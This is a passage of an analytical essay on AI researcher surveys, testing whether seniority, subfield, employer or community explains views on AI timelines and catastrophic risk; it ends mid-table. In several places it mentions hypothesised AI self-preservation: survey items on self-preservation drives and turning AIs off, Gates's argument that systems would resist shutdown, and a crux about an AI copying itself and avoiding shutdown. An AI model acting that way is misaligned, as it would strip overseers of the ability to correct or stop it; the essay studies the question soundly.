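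The two tables would agree with each other and with the overall figure if someone mistakenly swapped the 41% and the 71%, and wrote "more than 10%" instead of "at least 10%". People who had thought a lot about AI's effects would then be slightly more likely to expect either extreme, with 71% compared with 68% for the good outcome and 41% compared with 34% for the bad one. This is a guess, but anyone can check it against the public anonymised responses. Until someone does, the claim that thinking about AI's effects doubles the share of worried researchers is unsafe to repeat.

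On the corrected figures, the difference in worry between people who had thought a lot and people who had thought little would be seven points, no larger than the differences by time in the field. On a separate question about extinction, the median answer was also higher among those who had thought more, at 9% compared with 5% among those who had thought less. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear whether thinking about the subject makes people worried or worried people think about it more.

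### Who answered and who did not

Between 79% and 85% of the people contacted did not take part, and senior researchers were less likely to answer than junior ones. In 2016, respondents averaged 8.6 years in the field and about 2,700 citations, compared with 11.1 years and 4,500 citations for non-respondents. In 2019, 33% of respondents were PhD students, compared with 20% of non-respondents. In 2023, people with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person contacted.

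A shortage of veterans would not by itself distort the overall results much. Suppose that people with 20 years in their field made up 10% of respondents in 2023 but should have made up 15%. Weighting them correctly would lower the share who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance from 57.8% to about 57.3%.

The surveys would have a more serious problem if the veterans who responded differed from those who did not. Senior researchers who think that speculation about HLMI is a waste of time have a good reason to ignore the invitation. If many did, the surveys would understate the difference between senior and junior researchers. Grace and colleagues tried to prevent this by describing the topic only vaguely and, in 2023, by paying respondents $50. They also point out that only 7.6% of respondents had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI might arrive, so few can have been enthusiasts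 for the subject. That figure does not show whether sceptics stayed away.

An earlier survey, from 2012 and 2013, included the 100 most-cited people in AI. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Bostrom and Müller, 2025) reprints the letter sent to them. In it, Bostrom and Müller warned that the results would reflect researchers' actual views only "if we get nearly everybody to express their opinion", and asked people to reply even if they thought the exercise misguided. Only 29 replied. Their median date for a 50% chance of human-level AI was 2050, ten years later than the median for all the survey's groups combined. But members of a Greek AI association also gave 2050, and many of the other respondents had attended a conference on artificial general intelligence. The ten-year gap may therefore reflect the views of people who attend such conferences more than any effect of eminence.

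The four later surveys are also limited because most of their respondents had short careers. The median career length was six years in 2016, and the median time in an area of AI was five years in 2023. Half of the 2023 respondents had therefore started in their area in about 2018 or later, when deep learning was already the standard method. As a result, the surveys mostly compare people from the same training cohort.

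The surveys can't show whether researchers trained in symbolic AI are unusually sceptical, because even the most senior respondents are mostly not the people the stereotype describes. In 2023, the most senior group by PhD date was everyone who had started by 2003, which combined people who began in 1985, when symbolic methods were standard, with people who began in 2002, when statistical machine learning was well established. Researchers who had retired or no longer published at these conferences were not invited. On risk, the surveys show no sign of a sharp break between people who trained before deep learning took over and those who trained during its rise. People who started a PhD by 2013 and people who started by 2018 gave almost identical answers, at 58.5% and 58.8%.

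### Objections to the questions

Some prominent researchers think the surveys' questions are badly framed. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, said in 2024 that many of the questions were written from the point of view of people already worried about existential risk. He noted that some required respondents to assume HLMI would be built, which not every researcher accepts. Katja Grace replied that at least one survey should measure whether researchers consider existential risk a concern.

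Dietterich's point about assumptions matters especially for comparisons by seniority. A respondent might think that AI poses little danger because it will never become very capable, but a question that assumes HLMI excludes that reason. For example, a senior researcher might think there is a 20% chance that HLMI will ever exist, and a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if it does. A junior researcher might be certain that HLMI is coming and also think there is a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. Both would answer 10% and appear to agree, although the senior researcher's overall estimate of an HLMI catastrophe is 2% and the junior researcher's is 10%.

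Survey respondents also estimated, without this assumption, the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power. The median answer in 2023 was 5%, the same as for the conditional question, so the assumption probably did not inflate the overall results. But Grace and colleagues did not break these answers down by seniority, which would be the better test of whether senior sceptics worry less.

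News reports and commentators often cited the 2022 survey as showing that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance that AI would wipe out humanity. Melanie Mitchell, Hofstadter's former student, criticised this use of the survey in 2023, pointing out that the claim rested on 162 answers to one version of the question. In the 2023 survey, 661 people answered the same version and the median was again 10%, which largely answers the concern about sample size. However, the 10% figure is not representative of all the questions, since two other versions produced medians of 5%.

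Another objection is that many of the answers came from students and other newcomers, and that their opinions should count for less. AI Impacts, which runs the surveys, responds to a version of this on its web page *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). It calls it reasonable to worry that senior experts may be too busy to take part, and answers with the breakdown by seniority described above. This reply is convincing for the headline results, because if veterans and newcomers give similar answers, the surplus of newcomers has not shifted the average much. It is less convincing for anyone who thinks the most experienced people know best, because nearly all the answers in every survey came from people with much less experience.

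### Do people expect AI within their own lifetimes?

According to the Maes-Garreau law, named after the computer scientist Pattie Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau, people expect a wonderful technology to arrive just before they die. Assuming a lifespan of 80 years, a 35-year-old who hopes that AI will cure ageing can wait 45 years for it, but a 55-year-old can wait only 25. If the law held, senior researchers would give shorter forecasts than junior ones, the opposite of the stereotype of the old sceptic.

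Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested the Maes-Garreau law in 2012 with a collection of published predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. They compared each date with the year in which the predictor could expect to die. If the law were true, the dates should have clustered shortly before those years, but they found no such pattern. More than a third of the predictions put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away, whenever they were made. Experts and non-experts gave a similar spread of dates.

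Published predictions come mostly from people who want to make them, so they are a poor sample of researchers. The 2016 survey has a better sample and allows a rough check. If everyone expected HLMI in the year they turned 80, forecasts would get about 21% shorter with each eight years of seniority. The survey's 95% range stops at 15% shorter, which excludes an effect of that size, though the 2019 range does not quite exclude it. A weaker form of this pattern could still hold for some people, but neither wishful thinking about one's own lifespan nor scepticism that grows with seniority has had a clear effect on the dates that AI researchers give.

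## Surveys comparing subfields, employers and knowledge of AI safety

In the large surveys, career length predicted researchers' views on AI poorly. The people a researcher works among may be a better predictor. Two researchers who began their PhDs at the same time can read different papers, attend different conferences and depend on different funders. If one works on AI safety, which aims to prevent serious harm from AI systems, and the other on computer vision, they may disagree for reasons unrelated to seniority.

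### Safety researchers and other experts

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, and received 111 responses (about 10%). Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists. The table gives each group's average rating for six of the statements.

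| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry | Share of all respondents who agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing machine-learning paradigms can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 | 27% |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 | 43% |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 | 35% |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 | 42% |
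| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 | 51% |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 | 77% |

The safety researchers differed from the other groups on most of these statements, while academics and people in industry gave similar answers. But the safety researchers' averages come from very few people. Safety researchers made up 9% of the sample, and most came from ERA:AI, a Cambridge fellowship in which Field also took part. The published percentages are consistent with eight safety researchers among 86 people who stated their occupation. Probably only seven of them rated the statements, since every average in their column is a multiple of one seventh.

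Chance is still unlikely to explain the largest gaps. If answers vary about as much within each group as overall, the 1.7-point gap between safety researchers and academics on whether risks are overstated is about 3.5 times its standard error, while the 0.3-point gap between academics and industry is smaller than its standard error. But seven people may not be typical of safety researchers, and a fellowship on AI risk attracts applicants who already take the risk seriously. Field did not compare beliefs by years of experience, so the survey can't show whether community matters more than seniority.

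### Two camps or a spectrum

Field concluded that experts fall into two clusters. People in the first see AI as a controllable tool and tend to think that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn them off, and that catastrophic risks are overstated. People in the second see AI as an uncontrollable agent that will develop a drive to preserve itself, and think researchers should worry about catastrophe. These views correlated with how soon respondents wanted AGI. On whether people can always turn AIs off, respondents who wanted AGI soon averaged 3.4, and those who never wanted it averaged 1.8.

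The correlations show that these beliefs tend to go together, but not that experts form two camps, since the same correlations would appear if experts were spread along a line from unworried to worried, with most in the middle. The correlations are also fairly weak. Field counted two beliefs as linked if their correlation was at least 0.25, and at that level one belief explains only about 6% of the variation in the other. Since 43% of respondents called catastrophic risks overstated and 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about them, at least a fifth must have agreed with both.

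An older survey, *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022), also suggests a spectrum. It covered 327 active researchers in natural language processing (NLP), about 5% of those eligible. The paper used principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of answers on which people differ most. The strongest combination ran from enthusiasm for large models to doubt about them, but it accounted for only 11.7% of the variation.

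Opinions in this survey still correlated more strongly with one another than with demographic groups. People who thought a text-only model could understand language were more likely to see recent progress as a step towards AGI, with a correlation of 0.42. People in industry were less likely to say that private firms had too much influence, and this was the strongest correlation between a demographic group and an opinion, at −0.25.

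None of the ten strongest demographic correlations involved seniority, although 41% of respondents were faculty or senior managers and a fifth had published their first NLP research before 2009. The weakest of the ten was 0.19, so no seniority category explained more than about 4% of the variation in any answer. A steady trend across whole careers could be somewhat stronger, because Michael and colleagues compared one category at a time with everyone else. In one minor pattern, respondents with more than 20 publications were more likely to think that most NLP research was of dubious scientific value, which is a doubt about colleagues' work rather than about what AI can do.

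The survey took place in May and June 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, so its percentages are out of date. Its finding that researchers misjudge their colleagues' views may have lasted better. Respondents guessed on average that 47% of their colleagues believed scaled-up versions of existing techniques could solve practically any important problem in the field, but only 17% did. If researchers can misjudge their own colleagues by 30 points on a subject they constantly argue about, their impressions of what older or younger researchers believe may be just as unreliable.

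### Does knowing the arguments make people worry?

Field suggests that many sceptics have simply not encountered the arguments. One of the best known is instrumental convergence, the idea behind Hinton's fear that AI systems would seek control whatever their goals. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. (Field's abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of it, but that is the share who knew it at least fairly well.) Respondents who were more familiar with safety concepts tended to be more concerned. Among those who knew about scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% thought we could always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the others.

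Part of this gap comes from the safety researchers. About 20 to 26 respondents knew about scalable oversight, probably including the seven safety researchers. Those seven averaged 1.29 on the statement that we can always turn AIs off, so none of them can have agreed with it. Excluding them would raise the 15% to a little over 20%, which is still well below 41% but represents only three or four people.

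Knowing a community's vocabulary also shows contact with that community, which is not the same as understanding its arguments better. People who can define transubstantiation are more likely than average to be Catholic, but this does not show that learning the definition would convert everyone else.

Field tested the effect of the arguments more directly by randomly assigning each respondent one of four short texts. Three were warnings by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a *WIRED* article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. Respondents rated the nine statements before and after reading. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the texts had similar effects.

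Field interprets this as a sign that experts hold stable worldviews, but the experiment was too small to support much of a conclusion. Only 87 people finished it, about 22 per text, and comparing two groups of that size would reliably detect only differences of about 0.85 standard deviations or more. A few minutes' reading is also a weak test of what years of familiarity might do.

Longer conversations may have more effect. Field based the nine statements on interviews that Vael Gates conducted with machine-learning researchers in early 2022. Gates spoke to 97 people for 40 to 60 minutes each and presented the arguments that highly intelligent systems would fail to pursue exactly what their designers intended, and that such systems would have an incentive to stop people from shutting them off. Of the 95 who responded to the first argument, 55 accepted it at some point in the conversation.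 Five or six months later, about half of the interviewees said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, but they were reporting on themselves to their interviewer, and Gates had no comparison group.

Everyone heard the same arguments, so the interviews help show who finds them convincing. Age made little difference. If anything, people who rejected the arguments were a couple of years younger than those who accepted them. They also had a lower average h-index, a measure of how many well-cited papers a person has written. Researchers at higher-ranked universities were more sympathetic to the arguments, with a correlation of 0.37. People in universities and in industry differed little. But half of the interviewees were 30 or younger and the oldest was about 56, so the interviews provide almost no evidence about researchers who trained in the heyday of symbolic AI.

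Research area seemed to matter more. Over 80% of people working on statistical inference, or on near-term safety and related topics such as privacy, accepted the first argument. Fewer than half of those in computer vision, language processing and theory did. However, these results depend on the method of assigning people to areas. Of the people assigned to deep learning based on their websites and Google Scholar profiles, 65% accepted the argument, but most of those assigned to it based on how they described their work in the interview did not. Many of the groups were also very small, and the person who labelled most of the answers knew who had given them.

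### Conferences and job titles

For *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) surveyed people in 2018 at two general AI conferences and one devoted to human-level AI. They used answers from 157 experts, who estimated when AI could do various shares of the tasks that people are paid to do. They then related each forecast to the person's job, region, gender and conference in a single statistical model, which let them compare community with career position.

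People at the human-level AI conference expected a single system able to do 99% of tasks in 23 years, 54% less than the 50 years expected by otherwise similar people at the other conferences. None of the job categories, from graduate student to company executive, had a statistically significant effect on any of the five forecasts. Students gave longer forecasts than academics on all five, by 18% to 28%, which is the opposite of the stereotype. However, Gruetzemacher and colleagues did not test that difference, and the five results are not independent because the same people gave all five forecasts.

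Community was therefore the better predictor, but still a weak one, since the whole model explained only 6% to 16% of the variation in forecasts. Its effect is also fairly easy to explain, because people who think human-level AI is centuries away have little reason to attend a conference about it. The conference included a workshop on combining neural networks with symbolic reasoning, so short forecasts were not limited to people who relied only on deep learning.

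In their 2012–2013 survey, Bostrom and Müller also compared communities, asking four groups about AI that could do most human professions as well as a typical person.

| Group | Response rate | Chance of superintelligence within 30 years of such AI (median) | Chance of an extremely bad outcome (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 49% | 60% | 18% |
| Conferences on AGI | 65% | 90% | 24% |
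| Greek AI association | 10% | 55% | 6% |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29% | 50% | 8% |

Bostrom and Müller did not report ages, but described the most-cited authors as "senior and older than the average academic". The most-cited authors gave much the same answers as the members of the Greek association, who were published researchers but not chosen for eminence. Both groups differed far more from the people at the AGI conferences. Bostrom and Müller described this difference as a contrast between theoretical and technical groups, but they also said the vast majority of the AGI group did technical work. The AGI group differed from the others in its commitment to building general AI.

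Respondents chose the approaches they thought would contribute most, including neural networks and logic-based systems, and Bostrom and Müller found no relevant correlation between these choices and predicted dates. This is only slight evidence against the idea that loyalty to a method determines forecasts, because naming a promising method is a weak sign of loyalty.

Differences in who answered may have widened the gaps between groups. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a prominent critic of AI, refused to take part, writing, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." Bostrom and Müller pressed 28 people who had not replied and received three more answers, too few to show what the rest thought.

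### Employers and the belief that AGI is coming

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger survey by a team at University College London. The team analysed 4,260 responses from June and July 2024, from people who had posted AI papers online since 2020. When asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?", only 3% named existential risk. The most common answer was malicious use, at 11%.

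The 3% is not the share of researchers who take existential risk seriously. A researcher who puts the chance of human extinction at 5% and the chance of mass disinformation at 80% could sensibly name disinformation. The figure also depends on how O'Donovan and colleagues categorized the answers. Existential risk, alignment and control, advanced AI, and human disempowerment were separate categories, and together they account for up to 10.4% of answers. Merging categories would also raise the figures for other worries. The team combines four kinds of misuse and overuse into a group that covers nearly 25%.

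Karanam, the team member who sorted most of the answers, reports in the post *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that about the same share of researchers in universities and industry named existential risk. Researchers in companies were more likely to say that the public worries too much about AI, which fits the idea that pay shapes opinion. But they were also more likely to name hype as their main worry (7% against 4%), even though companies benefit from hype. A lot of money depends on whether companies need creators' explicit permission to train on their text and images, yet 43% of researchers in industry said they should need it, close to the 47% in universities.

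Respondents' main worries varied more with their beliefs about capability. About half of the respondents agreed that AGI was inevitable and a quarter disagreed. Of those who thought it inevitable, 5% were most worried about existential risk or alignment and 2% about hype, compared with 1% and 10% of those who did not. O'Donovan and colleagues compared these answers by gender, employer and three kinds of attitude, but not by career stage.

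"Industry" in these surveys covers a wide range of firms, so the results may not apply to the few companies that build the most capable models. Employees there have much more money at stake and see systems that nobody outside has used.

O'Donovan and colleagues also cite a 2025 poll of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Only 27% of Field's respondents thought existing paradigms could produce AGI. These polls weaken one use of the age explanation, though they do not settle the dispute over scaling. If about three-quarters of a field share a doubt, an older researcher who holds it is in the majority, and the doubt needs no special explanation.

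### The certainty trough

Closeness to a technology may also affect how sure people are about it. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who studied the guidance systems of nuclear missiles, proposed that uncertainty first falls and then rises with distance from the work. The people who produce the knowledge are uncertain because they know its weak points. People who are committed to the technology but only use the results are the most confident. Outsiders and people who favour a rival technology are also uncertain. MacKenzie called the dip in uncertainty in the middle group the "certainty trough".

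O'Donovan and colleagues cite this hypothesis and conclude that the researchers closest to AI are more uncertain about it. They do not compare researchers closer to and further from the technology, so their results do not test the hypothesis. They could begin to test it with data they already have, because they asked how much each person's job involved AI. About 75% said "mostly" and 20% "somewhat". If MacKenzie is right, the first group might choose "neither agree nor disagree" more often.

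On average in Field's survey, people in industry were the most doubtful that existing methods could produce AGI, and safety researchers were the least. This is not clear support for the hypothesis, because doubt is different from uncertainty, and someone who strongly disagrees with a claim is as sure as someone who strongly agrees.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues measured uncertainty as the number of years between the dates at which each person gave AI a 10% and a 90% chance of reaching a milestone. They concluded that people at the human-level AI conference were less uncertain than other respondents. For the system able to do 99% of tasks, the attendees' ranges were 53% narrower, but their central forecasts were also 54% shorter. A range of 5 to 50 years is proportionally as wide as one of 10 to 100, so relative to their forecasts, the attendees were about as uncertain as everyone else.

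### Four explanations for a gap between groups

If a larger survey confirmed that safety researchers worry far more about AI risk than other AI researchers do, there could be several explanations. Working in safety might have made them more worried, or they might have chosen the field because they were already worried (a selection effect). Their salaries might depend on the risk being serious, just as salaries elsewhere might depend on its being slight. They might also know more about the subject.

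Selection alone can produce a large gap in concern between subfields, even if nobody changes their mind. In a hypothetical group of 10,000 machine-learning students, 2,000 are seriously worried about AI. If 5% of the worried students and 0.1% of the others go into safety, the field gains 100 worried people and 8 unworried ones. About 93% of the students entering safety are then worried, compared with 19% of those who went elsewhere.

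Some disagreement must also have causes other than today's subfields, because it predates them. Bostrom and Müller describe a poll of British and American computer scientists that Donald Michie published in 1973. Of those who answered a question about machines taking over human affairs, about half called the risk negligible and most of the rest called it substantial. None of them had trained in deep learning or belonged to an AI safety community.

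Researchers could separate selection from influence by studying a fellowship with more good applicants than places. They could survey all applicants, repeat the survey three years later, and compare those who narrowly got in with those who narrowly missed out. Both groups chose to apply, so a later difference between them would probably come from the fellowship. For example, on whether catastrophic risks are overstated, fellows might average 1.6, narrowly rejected applicants 1.8, and researchers who never applied 3.3. The fellowship would then explain about 0.2 points of the 1.7-point gap between fellows and researchers who never applied, and selection would explain most of the rest. The comparison could understate the effect of working in safety, because some rejected applicants would find another way into the field.

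The effect of pay is easiest to see when people change employer without choosing to, for instance when a company buys a small laboratory. If the laboratory's staff then began to play down the risks of their new owner's products, while similar researchers elsewhere did not, their choice of employer could not explain the difference. Comparing people who chose to join a company with people who stayed in universities is less informative, because those who dislike the company's aims are less likely to apply.

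Testing whether one group knows more requires questions whose answers both sides accept. A vocabulary test drawn from one group's literature favours that group, so a fair test would ask both groups to predict the results of experiments on AI systems before anyone runs them. Gruetzemacher and colleagues included four short-term questions in their survey, one of them about whether fully self-driving cars would be available by the end of 2021. Of the 157 experts, 41 gave at least one answer of 0% or 100%. Scoring all the answers and comparing the scores by conference would show whether the experts who expected human-level AI soonest were also too optimistic about these short-term events, whose outcomes are now known.

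## Repeated surveys of who revised forecasts and who was right

Most of the surveys so far compare people at a single moment. Researchers who repeat a survey can see whether opinion changes faster than people joining and leaving the field could explain. Once the forecast dates have passed, they can also see whose forecasts were right.

### Thirteen years in fourteen months

In the summer of 2022, AI researchers collectively gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2060. When Grace and colleagues repeated the question in October 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, the date was 2047. Planck's principle could explain this change only if it came from newcomers to the field.

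Suppose a fifth of the field had joined since 2022 and everyone else still said 2060. If the field's date were a simple average, the newcomers' date, x, would have to satisfy:

0.8 × 2060 + 0.2 × x = 2047

The answer is 1995, which is 65 years before everyone else's date and 28 years before the second survey. A forecast of a future event cannot give a date that has already passed, so cohort replacement alone cannot explain the change.

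A fifth is also a generous allowance. The median respondent in 2023 had worked in their area for five years. If the less experienced half had entered their areas at a steady rate over that time, only about 12% of respondents would have done so since the 2022 survey.

The calculation is approximate, because Grace and colleagues average probability curves, not dates, and Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that building such curves involves a number of judgements. A version that uses probabilities is closer to their method. The 2022 forecast reached 10% in 2029 and 50% in 2060, and a smooth curve through those points gives about 35% for 2047. In 2023 the figure for 2047 was 50%. If four-fifths of the field had stayed at 35%, the newcomers' average would have to be:

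(0.5 − 0.8 × 0.35) / 0.2 = 1.10, or 110%

This is also impossible, but only narrowly. If the 2022 figure for 2047 was really 38%, newcomers who were 98% sure of HLMI by then could have produced the whole change. But a divide that large should have shown up in 2023, and people with short and long careers gave similar dates that year. If newcomers' dates were ten years earlier than everyone else's, they would have moved the average by two years, and the other 11 years would have come from people who changed their minds.

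The 2023 survey also covered six publication venues instead of two, but respondents from the old and new venues had similar opinions. A change in who chose to reply is harder to rule out, because Grace and colleagues did not compare the same people's answers across surveys. People impressed by ChatGPT may have been more willing to reply.

The timing also counts against cohort replacement, which should change opinion gradually. The forecast date for HLMI moved only from 2061 to 2060 between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, although the field grew enormously and had six years to replace its members. The date then moved up by 13 years in just over a year.

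Respondents mainly revised their views of the distant future. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast date for automating every job moved 48 years earlier, but the dates for 32 specific tasks moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later. Although forecasts shortened, the share of respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%, and the median estimate stayed at 5%.

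Turnover among respondents could explain some slower changes. The share who thought society should give AI safety research a higher priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 68% in 2022. If half the 2022 respondents were new and the rest had not changed their minds, 87% of the newcomers would have to hold this view, which is high but possible. Opinion on the pace of AI may also have shifted. In 2023, 35% of respondents said that slower progress would make them most optimistic. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The two surveys asked different questions, so the size of any shift is uncertain.

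### The 49 people who answered twice

One survey in the series compared the same people's forecasts at two dates. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues wrote to all 352 respondents to the 2016 survey. Of the 84 who replied, 49 gave answers that could be matched with their earlier ones. This group's combined date for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved from 2062, 46 years after the first survey, to 2076, 57 years after the second.

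Over the same period, the forecast date from the separate samples of researchers moved only from 2058 to 2060. The contrast with the panel could reflect Planck's principle, with existing researchers becoming more sceptical and newcomers offsetting them, but the panel was too small for its change to be statistically significant. The newly recruited respondents also had the easier definition of HLMI, which should have made their dates earlier.

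The panel is too small to divide by seniority, and the series has no matched panel from before and after ChatGPT. The surveys do show that a few years of progress need not shorten people's forecasts for HLMI. Zhang and colleagues' new respondents in 2019 expected AI to write a bestselling novel by 2034, compared with 2059 in the 2016 survey, but they did not expect HLMI any sooner.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

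In June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute began a much larger panel. Every month it surveys more than 300 experts (computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and policy researchers), 60 "superforecasters" who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting tournaments on world events, and about 1,400 members of the public. The panel's white paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), sets out to record what these groups believe about AI and why.

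Readers disputed one of the institute's early results. The institute had asked experts what percentage of panelists would say, at the end of 2030, that a "rapid" progress scenario was the closest match to reality. In this scenario, AI outperforms any human software engineer and finds new cures for cancer. The institute reported that the average expert gave the scenario a 23% chance, and readers pointed out that this treated a predicted share of votes as a probability.

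For example, one expert might be certain that 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. Another might see a 23% chance that all of them will choose it and a 77% chance that none will. Both expect it to get 23% of the vote on average, but the first gives it no chance of a majority and the second gives it a 23% chance. The institute accepted the criticism and reworded the result as a prediction of how panelists would vote, so the figure can't be compared directly with probabilities from other surveys.

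The panel's eighth wave, in April and May 2026, repeated a question from the first. Panelists estimated how important AI would be by 2040. On the scale they used, 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards; 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity; and 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. The table shows the average levels from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

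| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The figures for experts and superforecasters come from 264 people who answered both times, so turnover among respondents doesn't explain the changes. The superforecasters were more sceptical at first and moved about twice as far as the experts, which halved the gap between them. Individuals also changed their estimates more than the averages suggest, because increases and decreases largely cancelled each other out. Of those who answered twice, 15% raised their estimate by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one.

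The institute published these revisions only for experts as a whole, so they do not show whether economists or computer scientists moved further. In the first three waves, the professions gave similar forecasts. The institute made 408 comparisons between pairs of professions and found a statistically significant difference in 32, when chance alone would produce about 20. These results therefore give little support to the idea that economists doubt AI and company employees oversell it. The institute did not compare people by career stage.

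In the eighth wave, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed, and expected that agreement in 2050 if it came. Superforecasters gave the same probability but a date of 2047. Croxton's *'I was seriously wrong'* (November 2026) reported that some experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the next year.

The ninth wave, in May and June 2026, asked about catastrophes in which more than 10% of the world's population dies within five years. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave AI a 2% chance of causing one by 2100 if progress up to 2030 is slow, and 10% if it is rapid. Disagreement about overall risk could therefore come largely from disagreement about capability.

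### Sceptics and worriers who argued for weeks

In 2022, before it set up the panel, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 experts and superforecasters made forecasts and tried to persuade one another. AI experts gave a median 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, compared with 0.38% for superforecasters. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024), both groups thought powerful AI was about 90% likely by 2100, so they disagreed mainly about what would follow. Long debates did little to narrow their disagreement.

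The institute then tried a more intensive version with 22 people who disagreed about the risk. The concerned participants were all experts in the subject, and the sceptics were mostly superforecasters. They read new material and argued with the other side through a moderator, the experts for a median of 31 hours and the superforecasters for 80. Neither side moved far towards the other. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that, at the end, the concerned group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.12%.

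The participants also looked for cruxes, which are questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would most change their minds. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator would conclude that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. But the participants expected the answer to narrow the 20-point gap by only about one percentage point.

Much of the disagreement came from general beliefs about how quickly the world changes. The sceptics expected gradual change, which would give people time to respond, while the concerned participants expected fast change. The two groups' risk estimates were much closer over longer periods. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would have catastrophic effects within a thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40%. Many of the sceptics therefore accepted that AI could be very dangerous but did not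 expect that danger this century.

Gates appeared to have more success with machine-learning researchers, 51% of whom said months later that their interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs. But the institute had deliberately chosen people who disagreed, and many of them had already spent time on the question, unlike most of Gates's interviewees. Arguments may influence people most before they have settled on a view, which would make junior researchers easier to persuade even if age itself made no difference.

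### How dated forecasts turned out

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, and four of those 38 concerned AI. Three were about scores on standard tests: MATH, which consists of competition mathematics problems; MMLU, which covers dozens of academic subjects; and QuALITY, which tests understanding of long passages. The fourth was about gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

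| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. The four outcomes all depended on the same rapid improvement in language models. Counting them as one event, with each group's average probability, favours the experts' forecasts by only about 2.5 to 1. Multiplying the probabilities as if the outcomes were independent would favour them by about 65 to 1.

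The same caution helped the superforecasters on green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. Superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and experts $3.50. The superforecasters also came closer on the capture of carbon dioxide from the air. Across all resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both did no better than a simple rule that extended current trends. A group that expects slow change will do well in slow-moving fields and badly in AI, so a good score in one field is weak evidence of generally better judgement.

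The panel's forecasts for AI were also too low. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best model to solve 14% of the hard problems on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. This somewhat exaggerates the jump in ability. The set had only 15 problems, so 33% means five, and one reader pointed out that earlier models had each solved one but had together solved three. Such a small test also leaves a wide margin of error.

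The panelists' forecasts for longer tasks were no more accurate. In the spring of 2026, the best model had an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a human expert 1.5 hours. The median expert expected that task length to rise to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. While the survey was open, the evaluation group METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

A mostly junior group did better over one year. Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked 421 people to forecast AI progress in 2025. The research organisation Epoch AI analysed the results and found that 73% had some experience in AI, and that 80% of those had five years or less. Half expected HLMI by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that it would have an extremely bad outcome, so the group fit the stereotype of young people worried about AI well.

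| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
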